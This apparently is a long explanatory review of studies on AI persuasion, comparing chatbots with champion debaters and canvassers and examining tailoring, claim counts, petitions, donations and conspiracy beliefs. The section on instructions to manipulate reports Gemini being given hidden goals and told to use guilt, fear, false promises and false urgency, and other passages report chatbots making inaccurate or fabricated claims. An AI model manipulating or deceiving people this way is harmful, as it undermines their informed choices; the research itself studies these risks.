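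A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate: among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were better on both measures. Fine-tuning on good examples also made claims about 5 percentage points more accurate and left persuasiveness unchanged. When persuasiveness rises and accuracy falls, the cause therefore seems to be pushing a model to make more claims or have more effect, not persuasive ability itself. Rand's explanation in Scientific American is that a chatbot eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts "grasping at straws".

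If that is right, false claims are a by-product of making many claims and do not themselves add to the persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts, but the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. A comparison of all the study's conditions provides better evidence, because among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

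In the voter experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Telling a chatbot to be truthful is evidently not enough to prevent inaccurate claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined all these methods. They selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the language model, its training, its instruction and any tailoring. These had an average effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for all conversations. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 pp. About 30 per cent of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Effects of this size could matter a great deal in a close vote, but they are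 far from unlimited.

### Tailoring to the individual

Many people believe that the key to persuading someone is knowing their traits. The idea became famous through claims that the firm Cambridge Analytica had influenced the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum by matching messages to personal data. A language model could in principle tailor messages to each person in this way, for everyone at once.

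The levers study tested tailoring in three ways. The researchers gave models each participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They fine-tuned models on conversations that included nine further details, such as age, gender, education and party. They also gave these details to the reward model to select the reply best suited to the individual. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points (pp) to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no version added more than 1 pp. The sample was large enough to distinguish the average gain from zero, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64 pp.

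Other studies found larger effects. Dalmiere and colleagues describe four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), with 1,788 participants in total, on subjects such as exercise, the environment and giving to charity. Messages that ChatGPT matched to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than those it did not. Dalmiere and colleagues also count the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues as evidence for tailoring, although that study did not clearly separate the effect of personal details from GPT-4's other advantages.

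Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from different definitions of tailoring. Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological profiles, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used opinions and demographic details, so the British result does not rule out a benefit from knowing someone's personality. The format may also matter, because a written message can be tailored only if the writer knows something about the reader in advance. In a conversation, people say what worries them, and any competent persuader can respond to that. The "untailored" conversations in the levers study were therefore tailored to some extent, which leaves less for personal data to add.

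This cannot be the whole explanation, because tailoring sometimes fails in written messages too. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages customised to individual Americans were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message on the same controversial issue.

The benefit of tailoring depends on how differently people respond to the same argument. Suppose one argument moves half the public by 10 points and the other half by 8, and a second argument does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone gives an average of 9 points, and perfect tailoring gives 10. If the figures were 14 and 4, the untailored average would still be 9, but perfect tailoring would give 14. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small benefit they found from tailoring as evidence that political arguments are closer to the first case, in which an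 argument that works well on one person usually works well on others.

Tailoring also requires a model to predict correctly what will appeal to whom. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* cites a test of nine language models on the opinions of 22 American demographic groups, in which none represented the groups' opinions accurately. Those were early models, and newer ones may do better. The best current estimate of the gain from tailoring in political conversation is about half a point. Knowing a person's age, party and opinions does not make that person easy to persuade, though a gain of that size could be worth having for a campaign that reaches millions of people.

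### Instructions to manipulate

The strategies in the levers study may have been too polite. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in some conversations, told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. In others they gave it the same goal but did not mention manipulation, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

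In the conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent otherwise. Because both sets of replies included some manipulation, the comparison is between more and less of it, rather than with purely honest argument.

On public policy, the additional manipulation made no significant difference to people's beliefs, their willingness to sign a petition or their donations. The results on money and health were mixed. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The manipulative instruction did more to strengthen the views of people who already leaned towards the model's choice, but it was no better at reversing people's views or getting them to invest their bonus. In the health task, about invented food supplements,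 it reversed more people's preferences than the other instruction did. Gemini was generally less persuasive on health, and participants in that task found it repetitive and less knowledgeable, so the manipulative instruction may have had more room to improve its performance.

Results also varied by technique. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the persuadee's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause. For instance, the model may have appealed to guilt when a persuadee was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

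Manipulation therefore sometimes beat a more straightforward approach, but usually did not. But the stakes were small, and every conversation was with a stranger. Appeals to guilt and fear may be more powerful when they come from someone the person being persuaded depends on.

### Political action

The levers study measured the gains from training and prompting only as changes in ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same methods get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked some participants to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from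 the organisation. A control group talked with an AI system about a neutral topic.

The conversations lasted about seven minutes and had a large effect on signing. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, or about 13 and 20 more people in every hundred. The effect on giving was smaller, with participants in the first experiment giving the organisation an extra 8 pence on average.

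The methods that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. One was for the model to give information about the issue, as in the levers study. Others aimed more directly at action, such as helping people plan when and how they would sign, or starting with a small commitment and working up to a larger one.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing |
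|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model free to choose | 23.7 pp |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Giving people information about the issue changed their attitudes more than any other strategy did, but it was the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. In the first experiment, its effect on support for the petition was almost three times that of other instructions, while its effect on signing was about the same. People who said they had learned more were no more likely to sign.

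The researchers report no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but they could easily have missed a moderate one, because with only eight strategies a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, which makes any pattern harder to detect. The evidence that information performed poorly is stronger, because it comes from a direct comparison.

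A further analysis suggests why the results differ. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already did. Supporters do not need more reasons to agree but may need a prompt to act, so an organisation that wants signatures would probably gain more by directing its chatbot at sympathisers than by giving it better facts.

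## AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Most early contests set AI systems against people with little skill, preparation or incentive, or used a model that was already old. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to avoid these weaknesses in the study whose design was used above as the standard example. The researchers work at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Stanford University and the London School of Economics. They released the study in June 2026 and revised it that November. It is a preprint, a paper released before a journal has accepted it.

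The study consists of four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, conducted between October 2025 and May 2026. The first set AI systems against lay people and champion debaters on political issues. In the second, debaters returned after coaching, and the researchers also tested AI systems slowed to human speed. In the third, professional canvassers argued about the same issues, and in the fourth, canvassers and an AI system raised money for a charity. The researchers preregistered each experiment by filing their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the most striking one.

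The AI systems did better than every human group. Clark (*Import AI 462*, 2026) called the results "definitive", though he co-founded Anthropic, whose Claude models were among the winners. Simon accepts that chatbots can beat seasoned campaigners at raising money, "at least in an experimental setting". Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) objects that people in an experiment have already agreed to pay attention. Other researchers can recompute the figures from published data, but they can read only 24 example conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld the rest because the conversations often contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

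### How the conversations worked

The persuaders argued for ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, admitting more immigrants and legalising physician-assisted suicide. The wording of each position included a drawback. For example, one position was that Britain should keep the monarchy "even if it costs taxpayers and keeps an unelected head of ...". The debaters voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else had to argue for the same ones. The choice of issues therefore probably favoured the debaters, if it favoured anyone.

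Six commercial models took part, from ChatGPT-4o, by then an old model, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the political experiments, all six were told to use facts, the strategy that had worked best in the levers study. Researchers had picked that strategy after tens of thousands of earlier conversations, whereas the human persuaders had to rely on their own judgement. That is fair as a test of what AI can now do, but it gave the AI systems the benefit of research that the debaters saw only later, during their coaching.

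The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone so that lay persuaders could not paste in replies from ChatGPT, which would have pitted one AI system against another. Human persuaders also could not type while they waited for an answer. A debater who had spent eight hours preparing arguments therefore had to retype them while the persuadee waited. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared text. The handicap matters because someone who answers voters' messages for a campaign could keep a file of good replies. The test with slowed AI systems, described below, shows how much speed and length mattered.

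The researchers neither told persuadees whether they were talking to a human or an AI nor asked them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. The study therefore can't show whether the AI systems did better or worse with people who recognised them as AI. Many persuadees probably did recognise them, since the AI systems' replies averaged nearly 300 words and arrived almost at once.

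It is unclear whether AI would keep its advantage if people knew which persuaders were AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and the American voters in the study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues changed their views although they knew they were talking to an AI. Neither result directly answers the question. That would take a contest in which participants know who is human, because they might trust a persuader somewhat more if they know it is a person.

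### Five groups of human persuaders

The 132 random lay people came from Prolific and were representative of the British population. They earned £12 an hour, with an extra £10 for the best tenth, and had no notice or practice. Like the crowd workers in earlier contests, they show how the AI systems compare with average people.

To find lay people with a talent for persuasion, the researchers ran a knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants. Over three weeks and four rounds, the entrants held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees. Those with the best estimated effects advanced from each round, but they weren't told how persuasive they had been. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the first experiment, and 87 took part.

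These selected lay people earned £24 an hour and had much more to gain than the randomly chosen ones. The four most persuasive would win prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Each conversation also paid a bonus of £15 multiplied by the persuader's effect as a share of the AI effect, so someone half as persuasive as the AI systems would earn a £7.50 bonus. The average bonus was about £8 per conversation.

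The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 continental champions, and on average they had competed for almost nine years. They had three weeks' notice, and each spent about eight hours on research and held about five practice conversations with real persuadees. They earned £30 an hour, including for research, and had the same prizes and bonus formula as the selected lay people. After coaching, 43 of them returned for the second experiment.

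The 19 canvassers who argued about politics came from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. They earned £140 an hour, competed for the same four prizes and received the issues a week in advance. Unlike the debaters, they had no paid research time, no practice in the chat window and no bonus for each conversation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Human effect | AI advantage (95 per cent interval) |
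|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected lay people | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 25 earlier conversations | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |
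| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI systems moved persuadees by about 13 or 14 points (the sum of the two effects in each row), roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. All five intervals lie well above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for any of the results. The AI systems' 4.6-point lead over the debaters was also larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over random lay people.

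The order of the human groups is less certain. The debaters were only 1.1 points ahead of the selected lay people, and the intervals for the two groups overlap heavily. A few weeks of testing crowd workers produced persuaders almost as good, in this format, as some of the best debaters in the world. The selected lay people did clearly better than the random ones, but they were also paid more and had more practice, so the 2.5-point difference does not measure talent alone. Entrants averaged only about eight tournament conversations, so some of those selected must have been lucky in the people they had to persuade.

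The canvassers did no better than the selected lay people, although they had far more experience. They usually canvass for charities rather than policies, and having no practice in the new format probably made the task harder. Still, the comparison shows that long experience of persuading strangers does not automatically carry over to online chat.

#### Issues and audiences

The AI systems led on average and on each of the ten issues, where their lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The researchers also divided the people being persuaded in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 groups. The AI advantage was statistically significant in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

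Only two characteristics, initial support and knowledge of the issue, clearly changed the size of the advantage. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial support, where three quarters of people agreed more than they did, and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, whoever talks to them, so part of this difference may come from the scale itself. The advantage was also somewhat larger for people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

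Of the persuadees who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. These percentages are easier to picture than a shift on a scale, but they don't show how far people moved. If the line between opposition and support is 50, a persuadee who moves from 45 to 55 counts as a convert, but one who moves from 10 to 45 does not.

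#### Dropouts and repeat participants

Between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of persuadees in each experiment met a partner but never gave a final answer. In the first two experiments, more people dropped out after being paired with a human than with an AI system, which could distort the comparison. If debaters had just persuaded most of the people who dropped out, the measured human effect would be too small.

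The researchers used Lee bounds, which assume a near-worst case, to check whether uneven dropout could explain the AI's advantage. As an invented example, suppose that 97 of every 100 persuadees finished in the AI group and only 94 in the human group. The method removes the three people in the AI group who moved furthest and compares the groups again. If those three had each moved by 60 points, the AI effect would fall from 12.9 to about 11.4 points, so such a small imbalance can't easily remove a lead of four points or more. In the actual data, the AI advantage remained above zero under the most unfavourable assumption.

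A different problem is that people took part more than once. In the three political experiments, 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, about four each. They discussed a different issue each time within an experiment, but some discussed the same issue again in a later one. By the fourth conversation, the person being persuaded may have grown bored or learned to distrust long, confident replies. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their quiz, where Claude's lead shrank as people caught it arguing for wrong answers.

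The software randomly assigned partners in each session, so a persuadee's experience did not affect whether the next partner was a person or an AI system. The statistical model also adjusts for the number of earlier conversations, and the results held up in separate checks for repeat participants. The reported effect is an average over newcomers and repeat participants, so it may differ from the effect of a first conversation with a persuasive AI system.

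Live matching also meant that persuadees assigned to a human had to wait until one was free, and some never found a partner, whereas an AI system was always available. Hackenburg and colleagues report that neither the waiting nor the failed matches altered the AI advantage. Because the human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, the researchers also checked for fatigue and found no decline in the persuaders' effectiveness.

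### What coaching changed

People have learned from machines that beat them at board games, so the debaters might have caught up after studying the AI systems. Until then they had also been practising without knowing how well they were doing, because nobody had told them how far their persuadees moved. The researchers built a coaching tool that gave the 43 returning debaters four things:

- a chat with the AI that had beaten them, in which they could try out arguments;
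- the instructions that the researchers had given it;
- transcripts of their own earlier conversations, marked with how far each persuadee had moved;
- the reply that the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

A debater who had failed to persuade someone on the state pension age could therefore go back to the first objection and compare the two answers. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the tool, then argued about the same issues for the same rewards.

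The debaters' messages became about 19 per cent longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent. It is much less clear whether they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.0 point, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5.

The interval includes zero, so this result could have occurred even if coaching had no effect. Persuadees differ greatly in how far they move, so a group's average depends partly on which persuadees it happened to meet. If coaching did nothing, a difference of at least 1.0 point, in either direction, would still appear in about one study in five. The interval also includes a gain of 2 points, which would be worth having, so the result doesn't show that coaching is useless. Reliably detecting a gain of 1.0 point would take roughly four or five times as much data.

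The averages for the two experiments suggest a slightly larger gain, from 8.3 to 9.7 points. However, 13 of the original debaters did not return, and the AI systems were about a point more persuasive in the second experiment. No group of debaters returned without coaching, so any improvement might have come from extra practice and familiarity with the issues rather than from the tool.

Even a gain at the top of the interval would not have made the debaters as persuasive as the AI systems. But eight hours is a short time to change habits formed over nine years of competition, and the experiment didn't test what a few months of feedback would do. The debaters could also apply what they had learned only as fast as they could type. When the researchers slowed the AI systems down and shortened their messages to match the debaters', the coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI systems.

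### Differences between individual persuaders

A group average might hide one or two people who are more persuasive than any AI system, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The 43 coached debaters each have two estimates, from before and after coaching, for a total of 318. None exceeded the AI systems' average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below that average.

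The estimates for individual persuaders are imprecise because a random lay person had only about eight conversations and a debater about 18. If the shifts of individual persuadees have a standard deviation of 20 points, a debater's average over 18 conversations could easily be 9 points too high or too low. In a list of 318 such averages, many people would appear to beat the AI systems through luck alone.

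The researchers dealt with this by pulling each persuader's estimate towards the average for their group, more strongly when the person had few conversations. Someone who seems to move people by 20 points after eight conversations is more likely to be a good persuader who got lucky than an exceptional one. The adjustment makes the estimates better overall, but it also makes extreme values rare, even genuine ones. The method is therefore part of the reason nobody scored above the AI systems.

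When Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were statistically significantly above the AI effect. If every human persuader were exactly as good as the AI systems, chance would produce about 16 such results, so three is not evidence that any of the humans were better. Some of the three may still be better, and inviting them back for a few hundred more conversations would test this.

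There is firmer evidence that the persuaders within each group differed little. The researchers used the spread in each group to calculate the probability that a new member would be more persuasive than the AI systems. This probability was highest for the selected lay people, at 0.09 per cent, or about one person in 1,100. Given the size of the AI advantage, that figure implies that the selected lay people's true effects have a standard deviation of only about 2 points, so most of them lie within 2 points of the group's average.

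The figure of one in 1,100 is uncertain because it assumes that a bell curve drawn from 87 crowd workers also describes exceptional persuaders, for whom there are no observations. They may not fit that curve. The format may also have reduced the differences between people. Everyone argued for the same ten positions in short typed messages, which left little room for charm, a good voice or a reputation. People who differ by 2 points in a chat window might differ by more when they speak.

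These results support superpersuasion in its second sense, persuading better than the best people, for typed conversations about policy with strangers, as long as debaters and canvassers are a fair sample of the best. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an advantage over strangers may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts. A family doctor who has treated a patient for 20 years might well be better than both a champion debater and an AI system at persuading that patient to drink less.

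### Raising money for Save the Children

The petition experiments showed that what changes attitudes most may not be what gets people to act, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with either an AI system or a canvasser for a median of ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An active control group had the same choice.

The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the canvassers. All 18 worked for AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and could win the same prizes as before. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had most consistently done best in the political experiments. The researchers instructed the model to explain concretely what a single donation achieves, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research on political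 action.

Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus compared with the control group, or about 21 pence per persuadee. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The 14.7-point difference is large for a conversation of this length. The canvassers did worse even though they were raising money for a cause they knew and the contest was designed around their experience.

The first version of the paper reported a smaller advantage of 10.8 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. It put Claude's effect at 17.2 points and the canvassers' at 6.4, so nearly all of the change between versions is in the estimate for Claude. The conclusion is the same in both versions, but the 4-point shift is a reason to treat the size of the advantage as approximate.

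The claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective comes from dividing 21.3 by 6.6, and it is less robust than the difference in pence. In the first version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8 points. If their true effect were 3 points, Claude would be about seven times as effective as the canvassers, and if it were 12, less than twice. The difference in pence would change much less in proportion.

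Claude's lead over the canvassers came from both more people giving and larger gifts. According to the first version, the share of persuadees who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pence higher.

The researchers also asked persuadees about seven ways a conversation might encourage giving, such as stirring emotions, making them expect to regret a refusal, or helping them plan when and how to act. Persuadees rated Claude higher on all seven, with the largest difference in planning, although its instructions mentioned only the effects of a donation. These ratings are weak evidence that Claude used many techniques well without being told to. People who enjoyed a conversation tend to rate everything about it more favourably, and someone who has just given away 80 pence has a reason to remember the appeal as a good one.

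The £1 bonus was also small, worth five minutes of work at the £12 an hour that persuadees earned, and they had only just received it. Donors whom AppcoUK's team had recruited for the charity gave an average of about £36. Much of a fundraiser's skill may lie in getting people to agree to a sum they will notice, which an experiment that caps the gift at £1 cannot measure. Hackenburg and colleagues say the results might differ for large or recurring donations, and for decisions such as how to vote.

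The experiment rules out one dismissive reading of the political results, that people only adjusted a rating to please a persistent chatbot, because participants in this experiment gave up money they could have kept. Some may still have given out of politeness.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the persuadees to a follow-up survey. Those from the political experiments again rated the policies they had discussed. Those from the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus and could again give part of it to Save the Children. The survey typically came ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments, five months for the third and four and a half months for the fundraising one.

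| Persuader | Effect on attitudes straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 15 per cent |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5 per cent |

Most of the change had disappeared. A person who had moved from 40 to 53 after talking with an AI system would, on average, be back at about 42. The AI advantage shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 points, and the researchers detected no remaining effect on donations.

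The follow-up is weaker evidence than the main results. The researchers did not preregister it, although they reused their earlier statistical models, which limited their freedom to choose a convenient analysis. People who reply to an invitation after ten months may also differ from those who ignore it. Because the figures combine conversations from different months, they do not show when the effect faded.

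Earlier studies measured how much of the effect lasted a month. In the levers study, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. David Rand told the news agency AFP, in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), that around half remained in Britain and a third in the United States, and that any effect lasting a month is comparatively rare in social science. If the effects of conversations with newer models faded at a similar rate, much of the loss would have occurred in the first weeks. The Miami canvassing still had an effect after three months, but nobody surveyed the British persuadees at that point, so the two cannot be compared directly.

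How much the fading matters depends on the purpose of the persuasion. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only a few days, and a charity that wants a single gift needs it to last only until the donor pays. A charity that depends on monthly donations would need a much longer-lasting effect than this experiment found. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations with an AI system would sustain the effect or add to it.

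## The number of claims as the source of the AI advantage

In the expert contests, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and sent each reply in less than a second. The debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over six replies, an AI system wrote about 1,760 words and a debater about 320. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won because longer replies have room for more claims, and more claims are more persuasive. They tested this explanation by removing the AI systems' advantage.

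### AI systems at human speed and length

In the second experiment, some persuadees talked with AI systems that had to write about as much as a debater and take about as long to reply. Software delayed each reply by a random time, averaging 92 seconds. Length was harder to control because some models told to write about 50 words regularly wrote more, and others wrote less.

The researchers therefore matched the average length over the whole experiment instead of the length of each message. Every day they gave each model a new target, based on what it had written so far:

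*next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)*

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of the sample. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If it meets that target over the remaining 60 per cent, its final average will be 51. Individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

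The constrained AI systems averaged 55 words, and the coached debaters wrote 59 words in 110 seconds. Under these conditions, the AI lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0 (95 per cent interval −1.7 to +1.6). The constrained systems were 4.2 points less persuasive than unconstrained systems given the same instruction to use facts.

The constrained systems tied with debaters who had been coached. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the unconstrained systems by 6.0 points, so the constrained systems might still have beaten uncoached debaters by a point or two. However, that comparison combines results from two experiments, and the gain from coaching was too small to distinguish from chance.

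The constraint changed both speed and length, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. A wait of a minute and a half gives the person being persuaded time to think of objections or lose interest. Testing short, immediate replies and long, delayed ones would separate the effects of speed and length.

### Counting the claims

Unconstrained AI systems made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and constrained ones made about 12. With the constrained systems, persuadees' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned were each about 12 points lower on 0 to 100 scales. Their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment were only 6 or 7 points lower, and they found the constrained systems more human.

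Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 groups of persuaders from the first two experiments, some human and some AI. The groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone.

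The researchers put claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling should help equally, whether from 5 claims to 10 or from 20 to 40. When the constraint cut claims from 37 to 12, the AI systems lost 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving.

A further analysis predicted each persuadee's final rating from the number of claims and whether the persuader was an AI system. After accounting for the number of claims, it found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders. The estimated difference was 0.9 points without the constrained systems and 1.4 points in the opposite direction with them. Both intervals include zero, though the second barely does.

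These results are correlations, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. A persuader who makes many claims may also know the subject better or organise the argument more clearly, and the estimated effect of claims would include the effects of both. If the person being persuaded is interested, they may also keep the conversation going, which produces more claims and perhaps a larger change of mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when they included both in the same model. This is evidence against length alone as the explanation, but not against knowledge or organisation.

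The coached debaters also fit the pattern badly. They seem to have gone from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6 after coaching. The constrained AI systems made about 12 claims in messages of similar length but were no more persuasive. If persuasion fell by 2.6 points each time the number of claims halved, the debaters should have finished more than 3 points behind. They may have chosen their claims better or explained them more fully, or something other than claims may have helped them. The number of claims seems to explain the large gap between AI and human persuaders better than it explains this tie.

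Arguments between people show a similar pattern. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. They compared 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one was successful. Of the nine features they measured, reply length best predicted success. Links to outside sources and material new to the discussion also predicted it. The replies come from a dataset that other researchers published in 2016, years before ChatGPT, so the advantage of saying more is probably not unique to AI.

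### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open:

- Claims may add up, with each one moving the persuadee a little further.
- One claim among many may hit home. Someone who fears that assisted dying would put pressure on elderly patients may ignore nine claims about suffering and cost, then change their mind over a tenth about safeguards.
- People may take quantity as a sign of strength. A persuadee who cannot weigh 37 claims may assume that a case with so much behind it must be a good one.

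The pattern in the data could arise if each claim had a small chance of being the one that matters to a persuadee. If that chance were 5 per cent, 12 claims would include at least one such claim 46 per cent of the time, and 37 claims would do so 85 per cent of the time. Tripling the number of claims would not triple the effect, because many persuadees would already have heard the claim that matters to them. If the effects of claims simply added up, the total would instead rise in a straight line, with the 37th claim adding as much as the first. But persuaders may make their best points early, in which case additive effects would also show diminishing returns.

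If people treat the number of claims as a sign of strength, weak claims should work almost as well as good ones, especially on people who know little about the issue. The AI advantage was somewhat larger among those people, but they also had more to learn, which could explain the difference. Attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if this explanation is right, the effect of the AI systems should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. The follow-up did not detect this, but that is only weak evidence against the explanation because so little of either effect remained.

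*AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*, The Decoder's news report on the levers study, implies in its title that people give up evaluating what they read. But if one relevant claim usually persuades them, they may be evaluating the information quite well, which would make the result less worrying.

### Removing the facts

Research on conspiracy theories offers a more direct test, because researchers can tell an AI system to leave the facts out. The work began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked believers to describe a theory and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The study included 2,190 believers, and a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per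 cent of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a science news summary.

*Science*, which published the study, has since attached an expression of concern to it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers did not apply the screening criteria as the paper described, and that a coding error added spliced rows to the public data. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. *Science* was still evaluating the corrections when it issued the notice.

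The main finding no longer depends on that dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two new experiments with 2,193 Americans and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In separate conditions, they:

- told participants that the AI would try to change their minds;
- presented the conversation as a debate;
- instructed the AI to inform and not to persuade;
- roughly halved the length of its replies;
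- replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the participant's reasons.

None of these changes substantially reduced the effect. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or arguments, though it could still say that the theory was false. Because participants were randomly assigned to conditions, this result is stronger evidence for the importance of facts than the claim counts from the expert contests are.

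The result for shorter replies seems to conflict with the idea that more claims are better. One possible reason is that participants had already written down why they believed the theory. An AI system that knows someone's reasons can answer them directly, without making many claims in the hope that one will persuade. The experiment may also have missed a moderate drop in the effect, since the researchers chose the sample size to detect a halving. Costello and his co-authors suggest that people might do as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence, but did not test human persuaders.

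Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that the success of an argument depends on how people see the AI that makes it. In transcripts from the 2024 study, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources. One told the chatbot that it interpreted everything "as sunshine and rainbows". If others deferred to the chatbot because they thought it knew everything, researchers might credit its arguments with an effect that came partly from its reputation.

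*Just the Facts* answers part of this objection, because the effect persisted when participants knew the AI was trying to persuade them. Reputation also cannot explain why the effect shrank when the same kind of AI system had to argue without facts. But all participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiments do not show whether the same evidence would be as persuasive coming from a person.

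### Confident language

Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet won their quiz partly by sounding certain, because it used more maximisers, such as "completely", than people did. They also counted boosters, words such as "deeply" that strengthen a statement without taking it to the extreme, but these did not help explain Claude's lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the test on the expert contests. The AI systems used fewer maximisers and boosters than the human persuaders but were more persuasive. They also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", which could have made them sound more certain. However, adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce the AI advantage.

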